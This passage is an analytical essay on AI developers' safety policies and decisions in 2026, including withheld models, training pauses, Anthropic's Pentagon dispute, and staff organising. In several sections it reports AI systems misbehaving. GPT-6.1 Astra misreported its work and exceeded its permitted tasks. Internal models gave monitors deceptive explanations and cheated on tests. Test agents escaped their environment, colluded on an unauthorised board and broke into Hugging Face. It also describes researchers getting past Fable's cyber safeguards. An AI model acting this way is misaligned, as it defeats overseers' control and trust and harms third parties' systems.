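Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider the commitments broken, and that some now regard every AI company's safety promises as worthless. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, calls version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

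Anthropic has a defence against the narrow charge of breaking its word, since it followed a revision procedure it had published from the start. But the critics are right on the broader charge. Competitors were just as likely to ignore a pause in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it holds when pausing would put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it ever had to accept that disadvantage. People who joined the company or defended it because of the promise had relied on something the board could remove without asking them.

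The new policy drops the promise and relies more on publicity. Anthropic sets itself safety goals and publicly grades its own progress, although it doesn't treat the goals as firm commitments. One goal was to build an in-house system that could find ways around Anthropic's weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders the company rewards for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early. Another goal, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), is to publish proposals on how fast AI research should proceed. Goals like these probably help get work done, but a company chooses them because it expects to reach them.

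### Clauses that depend on rivals

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies that allow for rivals with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 is vaguer. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and says that Google's own adoption may depend on what others do.

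OpenAI's clause is the most protective of the three on paper. It keeps safeguards in place until a rival has released something, whereas Anthropic's appendix commits the company to delay only if it is far ahead or has strong evidence that everyone else is careful. In an ordinary race, with uncertain information about competitors, OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards, while Anthropic would be free to choose.

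Even OpenAI's rule has a weakness when several companies use it. If a newcomer releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, the established companies may each relax their safeguards until they are only slightly more careful than the newcomer, without breaking their promises. The requirement not to increase overall risk should limit this, but each company judges for itself how much risk it adds and can say that it adds little.

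Conditional promises can also raise standards, if every leading company is careful and can prove it. Amodei believes competition already raises standards through hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He doesn't name the practices, so nobody can check the claim, but it suggests why a company might match a careful rival without a formal agreement.

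### Scores for promises

Several research groups have tried to measure whether companies keep their safety promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. They broke each commitment into criteria and looked for public evidence that the company met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

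This method measures what companies disclose. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero, and one that publishes a lot scores well even if the practices it describes are mediocre. The zeros therefore show that outsiders cannot verify a promise, which is a problem in itself, but not that 11 companies left their models unguarded.

Other studies grade the policies themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already found among the twelve would have scored 52%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a clear threshold for pausing development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns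 on risks from AI, had a panel of experts grade seven companies for its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

All three studies predate the events of 2026, and none shows whether a policy changed what a company decided. A policy can score highly even if the company has never found it inconvenient.

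The dispute over computing power for OpenAI's safety research shows how hard it is to check a company's promise, even one that includes a number. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to that problem. Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune, citing unnamed insiders, reported that the team never received anything close to 20%.

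OpenAI later told a group of US senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team. There is some support for this in the original wording, which described the new team as OpenAI's main bet and included an expectation that other teams would contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for a specific problem, controlling superhuman AI, while safety work across the company can include making current chatbots more polite.

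The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year after that, it could keep the promise by devoting just 1.25% of its total computing power to safety by July 2027. Without published figures for how OpenAI divides its computing power, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the promise.

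### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to the public. According to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), the model could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in computer networks believed to be highly secure. Anyone with unrestricted access might have broken into many of those networks before their owners could fix the vulnerabilities.

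Anthropic made the best-known decision to hold back a model. Nobody outside the company is known to have required it, and the company's own policy didn't clearly require it either. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI and automated research, but not hacking. The decision did not follow from an if-then rule, although under the policy, Anthropic is supposed to weigh a model's overall risks against its benefits.

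According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He gave no figure for lost revenue. The lead probably wouldn't have lasted much longer, since by July OpenAI's models were capable enough to break out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. The main benefit of the delay was therefore to give defenders perhaps four or five months to find and repair weaknesses before similar tools became common. The government also restricted access in June, when the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models.

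Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a real commercial loss. The harm from releasing it would have fallen mostly on other people, and Anthropic was ahead, so it had something to lose by waiting. Being ahead also made waiting easier, because a company with a lead of several months can use part of it without falling behind, as Greenblatt's Plan C assumes. The decision therefore doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it were second.

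### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but announced on 28 September that it would not. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. In some tests it failed to report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

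Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had improved in some ways and was less likely to give up on a hard task, but it didn't meet OpenAI's standard for staying within its authority and telling users honestly about its work. Again, the decision doesn't seem to have come from a threshold in the published policy. The April 2025 framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, whereas Jain described a separate standard for releasing models to users.

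Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a modest setback for OpenAI. The company lost a major launch just before its annual developer conference, but customers already had a very recent model, since it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was no more than about two months.

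Commercial interest also explains this decision better than it explains the one about Mythos. Companies pay for AI agents to do tasks for them, and they can't rely on an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI might well have withheld such a product even if it cared nothing about catastrophic risk. That makes the decision weaker evidence of self-restraint. It is still encouraging that companies have a commercial reason to fix misaligned behaviour that makes their products worse, though only if customers would notice it.

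### Release, training and internal use

Both decisions concerned release. A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it and go on training a stronger one.

| What the company holds back | What this prevents | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Misuse by the public, and harm to customers | Internal use, training of stronger models, theft of the weights |
| Training | The creation of a more capable model | Use and sale of existing models |
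| Internal use | Harm by AI agents inside the company, and the model's help in building its successor | Training of other models, and sale of older ones |

Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November 2026. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the companies' most advanced internal systems had produced deceptive explanations intended to satisfy the people monitoring them. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can also teach it to cheat on them and get around safeguards. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models.

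Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise under discussion that would offer the strongest models only through scientific, mathematical and business applications. Keeping the models inside the company would reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would do little about the dangers that worry these employees most. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before the public could use the most capable model involved. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a deceptive model that helps train its successor could pass on its faults. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

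A company also loses less than it appears to by keeping a model internal. It gives up some sales but gains a research tool that its competitors lack. The model can presumably help with AI research, so a policy that restricts release but not internal use could widen the company's lead while outsiders know less and less about what its best model can do.

Companies have also paused training, usually after something went wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development because of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and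 let each team return only when it had met set security criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In late September OpenAI paused training of its top models on tasks that involve external tools.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, welcomed OpenAI's August pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, by choice or because they have to, not whether they delay for a fixed period.

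On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay, which was not prompted by an incident. The company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January so that it could protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

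Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*), so the delay would not let Chinese developers catch up.

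Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The company had also kept selling its models. It released new versions of the leading ones, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, although it has since paused the general release of newer models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

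The blog's stronger complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see when training starts. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even the blog accepts that some delay took place. Background law gives outsiders a reason to trust the company's claim, which no safety policy does, but it doesn't show whether the work done during the delay was good enough.

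Anthropic has also begun to restrict internal use slightly. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Goldstein estimates that new models appear about every four months, so 14 days is about 12% of the interval between models, and 60 to 90 days would be half to three-quarters of it. Research would slow by less than these proportions, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

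The wait is also shorter than the 30 days Anthropic's policy gives it to publish an analysis after deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. Researchers could therefore be using such a model to build its successor for two weeks before anyone outside the company had read about the risk.

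## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a supplier's terms against a powerful customer

Besides setting a safety policy for its own conduct, a developer can use contracts to limit what customers do with its models. In February 2026, Anthropic fell out with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) over two exceptions Anthropic wanted in a contract. Anthropic could withhold its model, but the department could withhold its money and discourage other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

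### Two exceptions to "any lawful use"

Anthropic had supplied the military since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer to put a model on classified networks. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude. In talks over a contract worth up to $200 million, Anthropic insisted on ruling out two other uses.

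One was mass surveillance of Americans. Government agencies can legally buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. A clause that only required the department to obey the law would not have prevented this.

Anthropic also ruled out fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Amodei accepted that such weapons might become critical to national defence, but he thought current models were too unreliable to run them. He offered to work with the department on reliability, but it did not accept.

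Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* summarises the department's position, which was that it must be free to put technology it acquires to "any lawful use" and that private vendors should not dictate how. There is a decent democratic argument for this, since nobody elected Anthropic, and Amodei himself agreed that military decisions belong to the military. But that argument supports buying from another supplier, and the department went much further.

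Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until the evening of Friday 27 February to agree, according to Common Dreams. If it refused, the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never publicly applied to an American company. It also threatened to force Anthropic to drop the safeguards by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude endangers national security and the other that Claude is essential to it. He refused the day before the deadline. Associated Press' *Anthropic 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands, CEO says* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the department's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress"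 on the two uses.

### A small contract and a large threat

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply chain risk. *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026) reports that Hegseth also said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

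Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. The full $200 million would cover about one day of its computing bills. Hegseth's wider ban was far more dangerous, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military and all supply Anthropic with computing power. If they had obeyed it literally, Anthropic could hardly have kept its models running.

Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a ban. It argued that, under the statute, the label could affect only the use of Claude in the department's own contracts. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter kept to this narrow scope and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. So an existing procurement law had removed most of the threat within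 a week, before any judge ruled.

Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has confirmed the figure, and investors still put $81.3 billion into the company's November share sale.

The military also depended on Claude. In late March it was still using the model in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Amodei offered to keep supplying the department at nominal cost until it had moved to another provider. That was responsible in the middle of a war, but it gave up the company's best bargaining position, which was that it could threaten to cut the department off at once.

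The two sides did not stop working together entirely. In June, Goldstein mentioned reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the same department, to work on offensive cyber operations.

### OpenAI takes the work

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Elon Musk's xAI had already signed one, and Google was close to a deal, though some of its staff oppose military work. The department could therefore lose Anthropic as a supplier and still have the technology. By September it was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Claude, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Withholding the model could give Anthropic leverage only until that move was complete, which took about seven months.

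OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the deal includes the same two limits as Anthropic's and a third on high-stakes automated decisions. It also says the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* calls this perplexing, since two of the limits looked the same as those that had made Anthropic's talks fail.

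The contract's wording explains part of the difference. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", whereas Anthropic had wanted limits even on lawful uses. Most of the limits in OpenAI's contract restate rules that already apply to the department. For example, the department may not use the model to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or its own policy requires human control, so the clause forbids nothing where none of them requires it. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. But the passage it published gives a version date only for the directive on autonomous weapons.

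The first version was also weak on surveillance. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented it "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources, the practice Amodei had described. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a new agreement. Words like "deliberate" leave room for dispute about data on Americans that an agency collects while looking for someone else. Even so, the amended contract includes much of what Anthropic had asked for on surveillance.

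OpenAI relies more on technical control than on the contract. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on devices such as drones, keeps its own classifiers running, and involves employees with security clearance in the work. These measures may let a supplier detect and block a forbidden use, whereas a contract only gives it grounds to complain afterwards. But the work is secret, and The Intercept (2026) objects that the public has to take OpenAI's word for all of this.

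OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not receive the supply chain label and asked it to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer. OpenAI may have been sincere, but its deal still hurt Anthropic by giving the department a replacement and letting it argue that a reasonable company could reach an agreement. Anthropic's refusal probably improved the wording of OpenAI's contract more than it improved Anthropic's own position. Without the public quarrel, OpenAI would have had much less reason to promise anything about purchased data.

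### Customers who switched

Consumers reacted within a day, according to estimates from the app analytics company Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). On Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times Friday's rate. Claude rose to first place in Apple's US App Store that day, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

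The change in use was less dramatic than these percentages. Lee does not say how many people removed the app, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. Daily US users of ChatGPT fell by 13% on the Saturday, but people who use it for work may not use it at weekends. Compared with the previous week, daily users were down only 2% and website visits 17%, though this seems to compare a Sunday with a Monday. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose by 3% on 2 March.

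QuitGPT, a website that promoted a boycott, counted about 2.5 million pledges to unsubscribe, according to Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*. That is the campaign's own figure, and people could easily pledge without unsubscribing. Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March, so they can't show whether the people who left came back.

Data on businesses cover a longer period. Ramp, an expense-management company, tracks the share of its customers that pay for each developer's products. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) put Anthropic at 14.3% and OpenAI at 35.8% in October 2025. By April 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, also from Ramp.

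The dispute did not visibly speed up Anthropic's growth among businesses. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that Anthropic gained 4.9 percentage points in February, which was nearly over when it broke with the Pentagon. Over the next two months it gained 10 points, or 5 a month. The dispute didn't scare businesses off either, though Hegseth's announcement might have been expected to.

OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract three days after announcing it, while users were leaving and critics were attacking the wording. OpenAI says it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. The boycott may have helped bring about the better clause, but OpenAI kept the contract.

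### Two courts, two answers

The department had applied the supply chain label under two separate statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Label under military procurement law (10 USC 3252) | Label under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Decision | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
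| Result | The department may not use this label | The department may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had already blocked the label temporarily in March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond. She did not believe that officials feared sabotage. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* recounts that Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology only days before he labelled it a risk, and that the government was still discussing sensitive uses of Anthropic's Mythos model with the company. Lin added that the department was free to choose another vendor.

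The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". But in their view the Act covers a supplier's conduct whatever its motives, and because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that it would design the model to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic later fixed those problems.

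This reasoning could apply to almost any frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's contract leaves it "full discretion" over its safeguards, which seems to give it at least as much power as Anthropic to obstruct the military. The difference is that the department is content with OpenAI for now. The ruling thus lets the department threaten any supplier that restricts its models for safety reasons.

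A department that can exclude a model for having too many restrictions could presumably also exclude one for having too few, or refuse to buy any model that an outside evaluator has not tested. Its purchases alone would give it limited influence, since a company the size of Anthropic can do without one customer's $200 million contract. Requiring contractors to meet the same condition would have a much wider effect. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns contractors that rely on Claude about legal risk and disruption, and some will probably choose a different model to avoid them.

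On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing. It has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

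Neither side has given way. On 20 November Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). After nine months, the two sides still disagree in public about what Anthropic refused to do. Michael complained that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is far broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes.

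### The Commerce Department's order

Another part of the government got what it wanted from Anthropic in less than three weeks. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either one, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it announced that evening that it was switching both models off for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

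Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had prompted this by getting around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that weaker models from several companies could do the same, and that recalling every model with a flaw this narrow would halt new releases across the industry.

Anthropic nevertheless added a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and computing power for testing them. Lutnick let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. He reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic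 broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

This is a very clear case of a state binding a developer. The administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and failed, an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). An order covering the same models in the same month succeeded. Congress had passed no new law. Lutnick used export controls, which long predate frontier AI, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known use of its kind. The White House order on voluntary early access, signed ten days earlier, had deliberately avoided licensing.

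This is consistent with the assumption that AI-specific law will not constrain AGI development, because export controls are general law, but it contradicts the broader assumption that the state will not constrain it. Anyone planning for a world without effective AI law should still expect officials to intervene with whatever powers they have.

The Commerce Department succeeded where the Pentagon failed because it had more leverage and asked for something Anthropic could accept. It could stop Anthropic from selling its best models to anyone, while the Pentagon could take away only a small part of the company's business. Anthropic also already believed in classifiers, government testing and even a statutory power to block unsafe releases, whereas the Pentagon wanted it to abandon a principle in public. Commerce's success therefore doesn't show that Anthropic would have yielded to an order to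 drop its two exceptions.

Orders of this kind are a poor substitute for a safety law. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of the flaw. The order applied only to Anthropic, although rivals' models could reportedly find the same vulnerabilities. It restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from training a stronger one, though shutting out foreign staff could have slowed its research if the order had lasted. Officials can also use such powers to push a company toward either looser or tighter restrictions. Within four months, the same administration punished Anthropic for restricting one use of its models too much and another too little.

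The order may also have made OpenAI more likely to accept the government's next request. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become the long-term default. Altman complained about the government "picking the customers", according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful, but it had also just seen what happened to a rival that declined.

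## AI company staff in 2026: open letter, resignations and organising

The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, and a frontier developer that lost its best researchers might take longer to replace them, because few people can do their work. *Researchers United?*, published by Brookings in early 2025 and written by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argued that these researchers have more power over the technology than people assume. One technologist had told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has since grown, but pay has also risen. Standout researchers were then earning $5 million or more a year, and by 2026 some could command packages worth a billion dollars, according to Lovely in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

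Staff also know things that outsiders don't, such as how a model behaves before its release and which safeguards the company skipped. Employers have reason to fear that staff will warn people about what they have seen or take their expertise to a rival.

But Brookings concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop the release of a dangerous model, since executives control the training budgets and anyone who resigns will be replaced. Staff have real leverage only when they act together and include the people who are hardest to replace. When more than 90% of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in November 2023, the board gave way within about two days. Staff who want more caution have never had nearly that much support.

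### Project Maven

The clearest case of AI staff making their employer give up business it wanted is still Google's contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons and let the contract lapse in 2019.

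The protest did not stop the programme, because Google's staff could withhold only their own labour and Palantir took over the work. By 2026 Maven had grown into a single piece of software that lets the military choose a target, plan an attack and carry it out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. The newsletter cites a finding that 20 people can now do targeting work that once took 2,000.

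In early 2025, Google dropped the part of its principles that ruled out applications likely to cause harm, less than seven years after adopting it. DeepMind's founders had sought firmer limits when they sold their company to Google in 2014. Lovely writes that the terms of the sale barred military use of DeepMind's technology and promised an independent ethics board. The board met once, and in 2017 the founders tried to break away. They stayed after Google raised their pay and that of their staff.

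Google has also become less tolerant of employee protest. In 2024 it fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. In early 2026 nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter against the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. More than 600 Google employees later asked its chief executive to keep its AI off all classified systems, but Google signed a classified deal for "any lawful use".

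Staff at Google DeepMind in the United Kingdom responded in May by voting to unionise, the first staff at a frontier developer to do so. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned over the contract, which he said had no binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance (Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*). Google kept the contract. Even with as many staff involved as in 2018, they would have found it harder to win this time, because six other companies, including OpenAI, had accepted similar terms and refusing would have left Google behind its competitors.

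### The break-in and the open letter

Most of the protests at Google have been about military work. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies began to organise over the pace of AI development.

In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Around the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems during tests.

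On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

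The letter asked for preparations for a slowdown but did not ask anyone to begin one. Gold, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, and other journalists described it as a call to begin one.

A copy of the signatory list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names from the first day, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. Almost half of the signatories worked at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

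Many of the signatories were company leaders, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported it (The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*).

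The signatories addressed their request to a government. They asked nothing of their employers and did not threaten to withhold anything, so the letter should not be counted as a case of staff forcing their employers to act. If the government ignored the request, the letter could affect the companies only indirectly.

The letter may have had an important indirect effect. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the start-up Thinking Machines, commented beside his signature that it helped to establish common knowledge. Before it appeared, a worried engineer at OpenAI could only guess how many people at Anthropic or Google felt the same way. Afterwards, the engineer could see who had signed, and everyone who had signed could see the same list.

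Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, found the letter far too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was vague but thought that many of the most senior signatories would not have signed a blunter letter. He is probably right, but the vagueness also let the companies endorse the letter without giving anything up.

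### Coxon's resignation and the Coalition

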